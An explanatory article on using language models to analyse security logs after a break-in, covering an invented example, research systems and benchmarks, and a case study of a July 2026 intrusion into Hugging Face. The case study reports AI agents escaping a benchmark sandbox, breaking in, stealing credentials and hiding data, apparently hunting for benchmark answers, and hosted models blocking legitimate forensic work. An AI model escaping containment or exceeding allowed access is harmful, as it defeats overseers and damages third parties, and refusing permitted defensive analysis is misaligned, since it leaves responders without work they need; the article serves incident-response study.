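# Using frontier language models to analyse security logs after an intrusion

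## What responders need to learn from logs after an intrusion

Incident responders investigate and contain break-ins to computer systems. To find out what an intruder did, they mainly read logs, the time-stamped records that the victim's systems kept of events such as logins, commands and network connections. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this reading. How far responders can rely on them depends on what the analysis requires.

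Nearly everything on a network writes logs. The *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2006) sorts the sources into security software (firewalls, antivirus programs, and intrusion detection systems, which watch for signs of attack), operating systems, and applications such as web servers. A single action by an intruder may be recorded in several of these logs or in none.

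### Six lines from an invented break-in

Suppose that someone steals the password of J. Reed, who works at a small accounting firm, and uses it in the early hours of 4 March 2026. Around noon Reed notices something odd, and the firm changes the password. A responder who arrives the next day might pull these six lines, much simplified, out of the firm's logs:

```
1  2026-03-04 02:14:07  vpn01    login ok      user=jreed  from=203.0.113.45
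2  03/04/2026 02:16:40  FILES01  4624 logon    account=jreed  logon_id=0x5A3F1
3  03/04/2026 02:21:15  FILES01  4698 task created  name=UpdateCheck
                                 runs=daily 03:00  logon_id=0x5A3F1
4  03/04/2026 02:33:52  FILES01  file created  D:\temp\clients.zip  account=jreed
5  Mar 4 02:29:10       fw01     allow  10.0.4.12 > 198.51.100.77  sent=2.1GB
6  Mar 5 02:54:02       fw01     allow  10.0.4.12 > 198.51.100.77  sent=4KB
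```

The theft of the password is nowhere in them. It may have happened months earlier, on Reed's home computer or on a fake login page, out of reach of anything the firm records. This is quite ordinary. In Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a security company's review of 661 of its own cases, 42% of root causes were compromised credentials with nothing further known about how the attacker got them. (Most of the victims were small organisations, so the share may well be lower where logging is better.)

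Line 1 proves that someone gave the right password for Reed's account to the VPN, the gateway through which staff reach the network from outside. That person could be Reed, working late from a hotel. Responders can find out faster by phoning Reed than by checking the logs.

In line 2, 4624 is the Windows event code for a successful login. According to Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*, the entry appears on the machine that someone logged in to. Line 2 therefore shows that a session opened on the file server, FILES01, but not whether the same person also logged in to any of the firm's other machines. The responder needs those machines' logs to find out. Line 2 also contains nothing that refers to the outside address in line 1, though the two lines share an account name and are two and a half minutes apart, which suggests a connection.

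Line 3 has a firmer link, because its Logon ID matches the one in line 2. It records the creation of a scheduled task, which is an instruction to Windows to run a program at set times. Microsoft's *4698(S): A scheduled task was created* explains that the Logon ID in such an entry can tie it to a login with the same ID, so whoever opened the session in line 2 also made the task. An intruder can use a task like this as a persistence mechanism, which is a change made to keep access after a restart or a password change. The full entry would also contain the task's definition, including the program it runs, but the responder would still need a copy of that program to learn what it does. On many servers line 3 would not exist. Correia (2026), in *Windows Task Scheduler event IDs*, quotes Microsoft's warning that Windows does not record the creation of tasks until an administrator turns that on.

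Line 4 proves that Reed's account made an archive file. The name suggests client records, but the intruder chose the name.

Line 5 comes from the firewall, which controls traffic between the firm's network and the internet. It shows that the machine at 10.0.4.12 sent 2.1 gigabytes to an outside address. The responder needs the firm's inventory to know that 10.0.4.12 is FILES01. The firewall counted the bytes but kept no copy, so this line doesn't show what was sent. The transfer is also stamped almost five minutes earlier than the archive it presumably carried. Either the intruder sent something else first, or the two clocks were out of sync.

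Line 6 helps a little. It shows the same server sending 4 kilobytes to the same address a day later, well after the firm changed Reed's password. The task in line 3 runs at 03:00, but the firewall logged the connection at 02:54:02. If the task made that connection, the firewall's clock is about six minutes slow, the big transfer actually happened at about 02:35, and the order of events makes sense. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the task having made the connection, so checking the firewall's clock against an accurate one would be better.

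A short nightly connection to an outside address may be command-and-control, the channel through which an intruder directs compromised machines, or it may be a software updater. If the responder concludes that the address belongs to the intruder, it becomes an indicator of compromise, a trace that shows an intruder was present. The responder then searches every other machine's logs for it.

### The questions behind the reading

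The six lines make a plausible story, but the firm needs answers it can act on. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's current guidance on the subject, ask responders to establish the sequence of events, the systems involved in each and the root cause, and then to work out how far the damage extends. For the accounting firm that comes down to five questions:

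- How did the intruder get in? Through the VPN, with Reed's password. Nobody knows how the password got out, so nobody can rule out that a colleague's went the same way.
- What did the intruder touch or take? FILES01, and probably a large archive. Even whether data left at all can be hard to settle. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, Sophos confirmed theft of data in about 50% and counted it as possible in another 4%, mostly because firewall logs were missing.
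- Which credentials are lost? Reed's, certainly. So is any password or key that the intruder could have read on FILES01, and the six lines are no help with that.
- Does the intruder still have access? Probably, since changing the password did nothing to the task. Nelson and colleagues want responders to look for persistence on other potential targets as well as on the machines they already know about, because a superficial search can leave the intruder at work elsewhere indefinitely.
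- What must the firm report, and to whom? That depends on its sector, on where it and its customers are, and above all on what was in the archive.

Some of these answers need stronger evidence than others. A responder can delete a suspicious task on a hunch, since little is lost if the hunch is wrong, but needs stronger evidence before telling several hundred clients that a thief has their tax records.

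### Where log reading falls in forensic work

A second NIST guide, *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), divides forensic work into four phases: collection, examination, analysis and reporting. It presents this as one simple model among many, which differ mostly in how finely they split the process.

During collection, the analyst identifies possible sources of data, copies them and checks that the copies are faithful. To check a copy, the analyst computes a digest, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for both the original and the copy and compares the two. Kent and colleagues rank sources by their likely value, the effort of getting them and how soon they will disappear. A log that overwrites its oldest entries is constantly losing data, so someone at the accounting firm should copy the firewall log first.

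Examination means extracting the relevant data from what the analyst has collected. In the guide's example, yesterday's firewall log might hold millions of records, only five of which are relevant.

Analysis means drawing conclusions from those five, usually by combining sources. In the guide's example, a network alarm identifies a machine, that machine's audit log identifies a user account, and a third log shows what the account did. The guide also treats a finding that "no conclusion can yet be drawn" as a proper result of this phase.

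Reporting means presenting the findings to whoever needs them, in the detail they need. When the evidence fits more than one explanation, the report should consider each, and the analyst should try to prove or disprove each one. The slow firewall clock and the second, earlier transfer are two such explanations.

Most of the examination and analysis in a case like this one consists of reading logs, and the two phases overlap in practice. An analyst examines some data, reaches a first conclusion and goes back for more. Here, the analyst has a reason to pull line 5 from the firewall log only after lines 2 to 4 have drawn attention to FILES01.

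### Why it is slow by hand

The invented case is easier than a real one because somebody has already found the six lines. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, staged attacks on test machines and kept the operating systems' audit logs, which record low-level actions such as each program's reads, writes and network connections. One scenario lasted 180 seconds and left 1,782,760 raw lines, which would take a person more than 20 days to read nonstop at one line a second. Another scenario of almost the same length left 193 lines, so the duration of an attack is a poor guide to how much responders will have to read.

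An audit log records small operations by programs. Even a responder with time to read it has to work out from these operations whether the intruder did something larger, such as copying the client records or moving to another server. Anand and colleagues call this difference between the logged operations and the larger acts a semantic gap, and count it among the reasons why investigating even a small number of alerts takes specialised knowledge.

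Inconsistent formats make logs harder to analyse. The six lines above write dates in three ways, and a European reader could take 03/04/2026 for the third of April. NIST describes worse cases. One log identifies a file transfer by its protocol name, FTP, and another only by its port number, 21. One source records the network address but not the username, and another records the username but not the address, so responders have no shared value for matching the entries. Some logs are binary files in a proprietary format. The NIST guide also prints a web-server entry in which much of an attacker's command appears as percent signs and number codes. A person can't easily see that the command tries to fetch a program and run it until the entry is decoded.

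Each machine usually timestamps log entries using its own clock, so clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. In an example from NIST, event A appears to have happened 45 seconds before event B but actually happened two minutes after it. A responder can work out the error in a few minutes for one firewall and one server, but establishing the order of events across hundreds of machines, any of which may be off by a different amount, takes much more investigation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) therefore requires an accurate and consistent time source for event logs, and protection against changes or deletion.

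The last problem is gaps in the logs, which more reading can't fill. Many logs have a maximum size, and when they reach it they overwrite old entries or stop recording. Intruders also alter logs. NIST notes that many rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, remove the evidence of their own installation. Often, though, the gaps result from the victim's own settings. Sophos found that cases where logs had expired too soon doubled in a year, largely because of firewalls that keep only seven days of records by default, or in some cases 24 hours.

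Intruders often go unnoticed for longer than seven days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In at least half of those cases, a firewall on the seven-day setting would have lost its logs of the first day of the intrusion before anyone noticed it. Sophos reports a median of three days, but 69% of its cases came from customers of its own detection and response service, which should shorten the time to detection. Kutscher also describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in organisations that kept logs for 90 days, so the records of how they got in were gone.

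NIST's log guide dates from 2006, and NIST's *Log Management* page lists the revision as a draft of October 2023. The difficulties the guide describes still apply. Nelson and colleagues write that organisations once finished response and recovery within a day or two, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months. The task on FILES01 runs every night at 03:00, so it could run many times during a recovery that long.

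### What language models offer, and what worries responders

Responders can use either a hosted model or an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, under the provider's rules and filters. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines. Either sort can work as an agent, which works in steps and can run searches, code and other tools. The context window is the amount of text a model can read at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a log of 1.8 million lines is too long to fit. A safeguard, often called a guardrail, is any measure a provider takes to limit harmful use of its model.

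Language models suit this work because much of it is reading and translation. They can read text in many formats, relate an entry in one log to an entry in another, and describe the result in ordinary sentences. They can also save a lot of time. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, its staff used a model to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days they would have expected, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Responders still worry about errors and refusals. A model that took lines 4 and 5 at face value would report, in fluent prose, that the data was stolen before it was archived, and the five models that Anand and colleagues tested often mistook harmless activity for an attack. A model may also refuse the work because logs of an attack are full of attack commands, and a safeguard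 may treat a request to explain them as a request for help with a break-in. Hugging Face used an open-weight model for this reason, after Anthropic's models had, according to Fortune (2026), refused much of the work.

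## How raw logs become a written account of an attack

A victim's logs usually don't fit in a model's context window, so a responder can't give the model all of them and ask what happened. If a company's systems logged 5 million events during an intrusion, at 120 tokens per event, the logs would total 600 million tokens, or 600 context windows of 1 million tokens each.

The main obstacle is that the model would see only one window of the logs at a time. In the Reed case, the login on 4 March and the small connection on 5 March would probably fall into different windows, and neither looks alarming by itself. Money is a smaller obstacle. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives the price of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, as $3 per million input tokens. One pass over all 600 windows would then cost $1,800, which is little next to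 the cost of a serious breach.

So the logs have to be filtered first. Keeping 0.1% of the events leaves 5,000, or 600,000 tokens, which fits in one context window. But suppose that 40 of the 5 million events belong to the attack, and that the filter catches 90% of them. The filter then drops 4 attack events before the model reads anything, and the model still has to pick out the other 36 from among 4,964 harmless ones.

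### Collection and parsing

Collection copies the files that the machines still hold into one place. Whatever the machines have already deleted is lost, and this can matter more than anything the model does. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a system that investigates alerts for the security team of a large internet company, then looked for the causes of its wrong results. Expired logs caused 61.8% of them, while unfounded judgements by the model caused 3.6%.

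Parsing turns raw lines into entries with named fields, such as time, machine, account and address, so that firewall and Windows events can be stored in one table. Every log format needs its own parser, and the formats keep changing. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) reports that Google's commercial security platform has roughly 1,000 parsers and gets more than 200 parser updates a month.

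A parser loses any value that its table has no column for. If the accounting firm's table had no column for the Logon ID, it would still contain the events from lines 2 and 3, but not the link between them. Parsers can also fail without reporting an error. If a software update moves a value to a different place in the line, the parser may keep running but put the wrong value in the column.

### Filtering and grouping

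Filtering reduces millions of parsed events to perhaps a few thousand, using hand-written rules such as keeping failed logins and severe alerts and dropping traffic to well-known services. The attack events it drops are unlikely to be a random sample, because those that most resemble ordinary work are the easiest to miss. A rule that kept only transfers above 100 megabytes would keep line 5 of the Reed case and drop line 6, the only one of the six lines from after the password change.

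Cadet and colleagues rewrote a standard noise-reduction rule when they analysed an infection by a malware family called IcedID. The rule excluded traffic to googleapis.com, most of which is harmless, but the victim's machine had downloaded the malware's installer from a Google storage address. The original rule would have removed the whole start of the infection from the data. Cadet and colleagues had a published solution to check their results against, which responders to a new attack don't have.

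Grouping replaces many similar events with a summary, such as "11 logins by this account from this address". This gives the model much less to read and makes repetition obvious, but the summary omits the time of each login. Ranking can also remove evidence: in another malware case, the system kept only the ten most frequent values in each field, so it dropped the eleventh command-and-control address.

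### Retrieval, interpretation and ordering

Retrieval selects the pieces of evidence that seem relevant to a question. Usually a small separate model converts the question and each piece of evidence into embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then picks the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's, so it can miss relevant evidence that doesn't resemble the question. Given the question "Does the intruder still have access?", the program might well pick an entry about the password change and miss one showing 4 kilobytes sent to an outside address.

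The model's main job is to interpret the selected evidence and answer the question with claims about what someone did. It can ignore evidence or present a guess as fact, but it can also connect entries that look innocent separately. In a staged attack that Cadet and colleagues used, one entry recorded a request for a digital certificate in the administrator's name, and another showed that the certificate went to an ordinary user. The model identified the mismatch and connected it to later activity under the administrator's name.

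Ordering arranges these claims into a timeline, after correcting any known clock errors. A timeline can easily hide the difference between a strong link, such as the shared Logon ID in the Reed case, and a weak one, such as the shared account name. To preserve this difference, Li and colleagues' system labels a link a "potential correlation" when the logs contain no direct connection.

The last stage, the written report, has its own discussion below because the best evidence on it comes from systems that don't read the logs. For the earlier stages, responders have three main designs, which differ mostly in who or what chooses the evidence the model receives.

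### One prompt over selected logs

In the simplest design, the responder picks a time range or a few files and puts them into one prompt. This is probably the best method for something as small as the six lines, since the model can process them all together. The method depends entirely on what the responder selects.

Cadet and colleagues tested a crude approach on a malware case with 3,694 log events. They filled the prompt with raw entries, starting from the earliest, until no more would fit. The prompt held 158 entries for Claude Sonnet 4 and 22 for each of four OpenAI models. The models identified the victim's machine but missed all of the attacker's servers and domains, which appeared only in later entries. Claude found 50% of the reference answers this way, compared with 100% when it was given retrieved evidence.

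This tests a bad selection more than it tests the design. A responder who knew roughly when the attack happened would have started somewhere else. Claude could also have read the whole case in batches, but by the paper's count that would have taken 192 calls instead of 8.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Loumachi, Ghanem and Ferrag (2025) described an early example, GenDFIR, in *Advancing Cyber Incident Timeline Analysis Through Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models*. GenDFIR stores each event as a separate piece of text and has a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, write the timeline. They tested it on synthetic incidents and set it to retrieve as many pieces as there were events, so the experiments show little about whether retrieval finds the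 right ones. They don't intend it for professional cases at this stage.

The system that Cadet and colleagues published in March 2026 is a more serious test. It takes its data from Security Onion, an open-source platform that collects network records and intrusion alerts. Prewritten queries each search that data for one kind of activity, such as file downloads or suspicious certificates, and return mostly grouped counts. The system stores each result as one piece of text with its embedding. It does this only once per dataset, so analysts can ask many questions without repeating the work.

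When an analyst asks a question, the system retrieves the seven pieces closest to it and adds a short description of the network. The prompt tells the model to answer with specific evidence or reply that the data doesn't contain the answer, and to list the pieces it relied on. The answers then go into a report with a summary and recommended actions.

In the malware case with 3,694 events, the alerts showed malicious traffic from one internal address but did not identify the person using that machine. Login records, which contained nothing suspicious, tied the address to a user account and a workstation. Download records showed that the same address had fetched a script from an outside server. Claude linked these sources by their shared address and named the right user. Intrusion alerts alone would have answered only 40% of the questions, because they contain no usernames.

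The main test used 17 malware cases from public training exercises, with 94,948 log events and 129 questions. Another test used about 15 minutes of a staged attack on a Windows network, in which the researchers had identified 26 steps by hand. Recall is the share of the reference answers that a model found. Precision is the share of a model's answers that were in the reference set. The table gives precision for malware questions with more than one correct answer.

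| Model | Recall, malware cases | Precision, malware lists | Recall, staged attack | Time per malware case | Cost per malware case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 76% | 96% | 100 s | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89% | 75% | 96% | 110 s | $0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 65% | 81% | 200 s | own hardware |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B | 71% | 30% | 81% | 376 s | own hardware |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 31% | 69% | 19 s | $0.09 |
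| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 29% | 58% | 17 s | $0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 28% | 62% | 18 s | $0.11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 27% | 46% | 18 s | $0.01 |

The precision figures are somewhat harsh, since the reference answers list only confirmed indicators and a model could be right about others. But some errors were real. In one case, GPT-5.2 listed five possible command-and-control addresses, including two that belong to Microsoft's services. DeepSeek considered the same addresses and kept only the correct one. In the staged attack, every step the models reported was genuine.

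Cadet and colleagues attribute the gap between models to how well each combines evidence from several sources. On the 42 questions whose answers were spread over two or more pieces of evidence, Claude's recall was 89%, compared with 47% to 53% for the OpenAI models. That explanation may be right, but something in the set-up could also have held the OpenAI models back. All four OpenAI models scored the same on 5 of the 17 cases, although GPT-5.2 came out more than two years after GPT-4. They also received the same 22 entries in the single-prompt test. None of the eight models is current, so their ranking matters less than what made the system fail.

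Claude's recall rose with the amount of evidence in each question, from 39% with one piece to 72% with three and 94% with seven. Fourteen pieces brought no further gain, and several of the other models got slightly worse. Claude also did better on shorter stretches of time. It found 96% of the steps in the staged attack when it analysed about five minutes at a time, but 62% when it got the full 15 minutes in one prompt. Some of the data no longer fitted in the prompt, and Claude started to summarise steps instead of listing them.

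Many of the misses occurred because the model never received the evidence, either because no query had extracted it or because it was not included in the prompt. Increasing the limit on prompt length from 20,000 to 60,000 characters raised recall on the largest case from 27% to 98%. The remaining misses were the model's errors. In one, GPT-4 gave the name of the machine's account instead of the user's, and adding a few words to the question fixed this.

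These results probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers developed the queries on the kinds of attack they then tested, and the queries cover 16 of the roughly 200 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Many of the solutions had been online for years, so some may have been in the models' training data. The largest case has 47,991 events, about a hundredth of the 5 million in the illustration.

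### Agents that write their own queries and code

An agent can run a query, read the result and use it to write the next query. The analyst in the Reed case did the same by turning to the firewall log after noticing FILES01. The agent can also go back to the raw logs, so it can still find events that a filter would have dropped. Hugging Face's staff used agents on their logs in July 2026. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a version in which one model starts from the alert and picks out data to examine, and another summarises the results.

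A model can analyse a log that exceeds its context window by writing a script to process the log and reading only the result. Luo and colleagues tested this step separately with a system called Sieve. The model receives a question, an example of each message format in the log and 100 randomly chosen lines, then writes a script that searches the complete log. It rewrites the script only if the script crashes, breaks a safety rule or produces output in the wrong form.

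They tried 133 questions on five kinds of log with 659,045 lines in total. For comparison, they wrote quick scripts of their own, meant to resemble what an analyst could produce in a few minutes. The two did about equally well on most simple searches. On questions that required counting, timing or matching events across lines, Sieve's error rate was 0.10 and that of the quick scripts 0.34. (The error rate here combines missed results and false ones.)

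Sieve's mistakes can be hard to notice. For one question, the model had to count failed logins to a server's main administrator account, and the log recorded these logins in two formats. When the model got no examples of the formats, it wrote a script that recognised only one of them, and the answer scored zero. A responder would have seen a script that ran normally and returned a plausible number.

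Li and colleagues built a full investigating loop. Their agent starts from an alert and works backwards towards the intruder's way in:

1. The model fills in a prewritten database query, for instance to find out which program created a suspicious file.
2. It reads the results and picks up to three events worth following.
3. The system adds these to a tree that records the state of the investigation.
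4. The model checks whether the new events really belong there, and whether the tree now contains a recognised kind of entry point, such as a file download.
5. If not, it picks another branch. If a query finds nothing useful, it tries a broader one, for instance by searching for the folder instead of the file.

The last step helps with gaps in the logs. In one investigation, a program had contacted a malicious address, but no entry recorded which script it was running. A method that followed only recorded links would have stopped there. The agent worked out the script's name from the text of a command, found that the script was a renamed text file, and traced that file to a downloaded archive.

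On 175 cases, 125 of which had gaps in the logs, the agent found the correct entry point 92.2% of the time. The company's previous system, which gave the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, much more freedom to write its own queries, found it 61.1% of the time. Each case took the new agent 185 seconds instead of 393 and cost about $0.10 instead of $0.16. With three other models, the new agent's success rate stayed between 85% and 92%, so the structure around the model seems to matter more than which of these models a responder uses.

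The agent has since processed 53,849 real alerts. The company's analysts spot-checked 980 cases and confirmed more than 96% of the results. "Success" in the experiment means finding how the intruder got in, which is only the first of the accounting firm's five questions. Most of the attacks were also short, with three to ten steps.

None of these papers compares all three designs on the same logs. Retrieval with prewritten queries looks like a good choice for familiar attacks, where it is cheap to run and predictable. An agent seems better when responders don't yet know what they are looking for, provided that something limits how broad its queries are. Li and colleagues found that without such a limit, queries returned so many irrelevant entries that the model overlooked important events or followed the wrong lead.

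### Writing the report

The last stage turns the timeline and the investigators' notes into a written account for people who will never see the logs, such as executives and lawyers. Google has tested models on this stage twice, with rather different results.

Google (2024) reported that model-written drafts cut the time needed to write a summary by 51% in a sample of 300. Its security teams also rated 50 summaries by people and 50 by a model, without knowing which were which, and scored the model's 10% higher. The system replaced long stretches of log and code with a short tag to save space and reduce the risk of invented details, so the model never read the logs. When the notes were very short, the model invented most of the summary. Google therefore left any incident with fewer than 200 tokens of input to a person.

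The later study was more careful, and its results were less favourable to the model. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, recruited 18 of Google's security analysts and took 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and now old Google model, summarised each incident from the investigators' notes. In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the original human summary 61% of the time. They found important omissions in 35% of the model's summaries and factual errors in 42%. Some of the errors would matter a great deal in a real report. For example, one summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the malware's first stage had already run.

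The analysts also wrote summaries, some from scratch and some by editing the model's draft. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 51%. The analysts in the experiment had to read up on an unfamiliar incident either way, which may have taken most of the time. Someone who has just finished an investigation already knows the facts.

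Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original summaries, and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons. Kramer and colleagues take this as a sign that a model and an analyst working together may produce better summaries. But the originals were written during normal work, possibly under time pressure, while the edited drafts came from study participants. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that participants wrote from scratch under the same conditions.

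Of the 13 analysts who answered a final survey, seven preferred to start from the model's draft and five preferred to write alone. Several of them found checking the draft for errors tiring. Another said that writing the summary was valuable because that was when they checked that they had followed every lead and that the story made sense.

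## How Hugging Face reconstructed the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the models' safeguards so that the scores would reflect their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models escaped the test environment through a flaw in an internal server for software packages. They took over a program that a third party was running on a cloud service and used it to break into Hugging Face through the system that processes user-uploaded datasets. Within a day they had administrator rights over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. No person directed the individual steps. The agents seem to have been looking for material about the benchmark, including its answers.

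Hugging Face knew very little of this when it started to investigate. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after cutting the agents off, it still did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI came forward publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face published a fuller account of the investigation, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

### The alarm

Hugging Face uses a language model for alert triage, deciding which automated warnings are real and need investigation. According to the 16 July disclosure, the company discovered the compromise from a combination of signals. For example, a machine might read an unusual file, contact an unfamiliar address and request new credentials. Each action has an innocent explanation, but a responder would want to investigate a machine that did all three within an hour.

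The triage worked, but too slowly, and two summaries of the 27 July report differ on why. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were rated too low, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), by ZenML, a company that makes tools for running AI systems, says an AI security agent did connect the signals, but the system misjudged how serious they were and never paged the staff on call. ZenML's version fits the first disclosure better. In both versions the severity rating was wrong, and it isn't clear whether a model or a fixed rule had set it.

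The agents got into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. According to OpenAI, they needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. An alert left unread overnight would have been seen too late to prevent that. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

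Once involved, the security team identified the dataset system as the way in, shut down the vulnerable part and cut the agents' network access. The last action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July.

### The attackers' own log

The investigation's main source was a very unusual one, some of the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face's staff retrieved from the outside server the agents used as a base while the staff were stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reproduces the relevant passage of the 27 July report. The staff used these logs to recover the agents' commands, then matched the commands with entries in Hugging Face's own logs.

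Most victims never get evidence like this. The equivalent in the Reed case would be the accounting firm finding the intruder's laptop with a full command history on it. The firm could then learn what the scheduled task was meant to do, what went into the archive, and whether the intruder also had a colleague's password.

Because Hugging Face had the attackers' log, it also didn't have to find the attack events among records of ordinary work, which is often the hardest part of the job. In the previous section's illustration, 40 attack events were hidden among 5 million, and a filter could easily lose some of them. Hugging Face had about 17,600 events that it already knew were the attackers'. At the same 120 tokens per event, they would total about 2.1 million tokens, or a little over two context windows of 1 million tokens each. The real figure was probably higher, since many of the commands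 carried long blocks of encoded data. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can decode and organise an attacker's commands, but much weaker evidence that it can find an intruder among millions of ordinary records.

Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs on the outside server, and a command in an attacker's log proves only that the attacker tried something. If an agent issued a command to copy a database, Hugging Face needed its own records to find out whether the copy succeeded and whether the data left the network.

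### Blocked requests and the switch to GLM-5.2

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with hosted models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, traces of the command-and-control channel, and payloads (the code or data an attack delivers to its target). The providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

The 16 July disclosure didn't name the models. According to both noze and ZenML, the 27 July report names the Anthropic models Claude Opus and Fable, and the complaint was that their guardrails treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

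These accounts don't make clear what stopped the work. The model itself may have refused the task, or a classifier, a separate model that inspects requests and answers, may have blocked the request. ZenML describes refusals, while Hugging Face wrote that guardrails had blocked its requests. The difference meant little to a responder who needed an answer that day, but anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know which it was. Hugging Face also wrote of "providers" in the plural, but both summaries name only Anthropic's models, so the case doesn't establish that every hosted model of the time would have blocked the same requests.

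Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It used a quantised version, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. Running the model locally also meant that the many working credentials in the log did not have to leave the company's systems, which might have justified the switch even without the blocks.

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, wrote in August that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. There must have been some delay, since somebody had to notice the blocks, choose another model and get it running. The 16 July disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay, and neither do noze and ZenML. Hugging Face hosts models as its business, so it could probably switch faster than most victims.

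The delay probably did little to prolong the intrusion. The agents' log became available only when Hugging Face was already acting against them, so the blocked analysis must have overlapped with containment or come after it. More likely, the delay made the company slower to learn which credentials the agents had taken. That could still be serious, because a stolen credential works until somebody revokes it.

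### Building the timeline

Once GLM-5.2 was running, Hugging Face had agents go through the log to put the actions in order, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials involved and assess the damage. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, puts the exact total at 17,613 actions. The company grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and divided the campaign into nine phases. The daily counts come from noze.

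| Date (July 2026) | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up command-and-control |
| 10 | 1,135 | Searching for ways in |
| 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face, spreading through its clusters |
| 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network, using stolen credentials |
| 13 | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

On 11 July the agents averaged more than five recorded actions a minute. The whole campaign lasted four and a half days, but only the last two and a half took place inside Hugging Face. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later corrected its wording to distinguish the two periods. The shorter period determines which of the company's own logs could contain traces of the agents.

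### Decoding the disguised data

To find out which secrets an intruder has seen, a responder can search the logs for text that looks like a password, key or access token. In this case, a plain search found only 25% of the secrets, according to noze. The agents had split much of their data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it, so secrets in the logs could look like random characters.

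According to ZenML, GLM-5.2 worked out the encoding and recovered the key, parts of which had leaked into the logs. Hugging Face could then decode the data, and found four times as many secrets as before. A team that had stopped after the plain search would have known about only a quarter of them, and might have left the rest active.

The 25% is a share of what Hugging Face eventually found, and the agents may have taken more. The company writes, in a passage that Schneier on Security reproduces, that it deciphered most of the payloads, so some remained unread. If the unread payloads contained more secrets, the true share would be lower.

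Decoding is a good job for a language model because the result is easy to check. Only the right key produces readable commands, so investigators don't have to trust the model's answer. Most other questions in an investigation can't be checked this way.

### Credentials, damage and decoys

Hugging Face had to separate attempts from successes in its inventory of credentials. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents also opened one stored object, which contained 136 keys. Counting log entries alone would make the 84 failures look far more important than the one success.

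ZenML reports that Hugging Face replaced tokens and credentials even for clusters that the agents had not directly accessed. It was sensible not to rely on the inventory alone, since the company had not read every payload. The inventory was still useful for working out where else the agents could have gone.

The disclosure of 16 July also credits the model with separating real damage from "decoy activity". This term suggests that the agents left false trails on purpose, but the disclosure gives no example. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes more of the 27 July report, which attributes the difficulty to thousands of failed attempts that hid the successful path. Perhaps "decoy" was a loose word for these failures, which would mislead a reader similarly. Fortune describes one command option that makes a system simulate an action without carrying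 it out. Anyone who overlooked this option would add a change to the timeline that never happened.

On the damage itself, Hugging Face reached these conclusions:

- The only customer content that the agents accessed was in five datasets. They also read records of searches that people had made on the dataset server.
- They read an internal database but didn't write to it. Network flow logs, which record how much data machines exchange, showed no bulk extraction.
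- They gained the ability to change source code, but the review found no unauthorised change in the company's published software. The digests of the published packages matched the expected ones.

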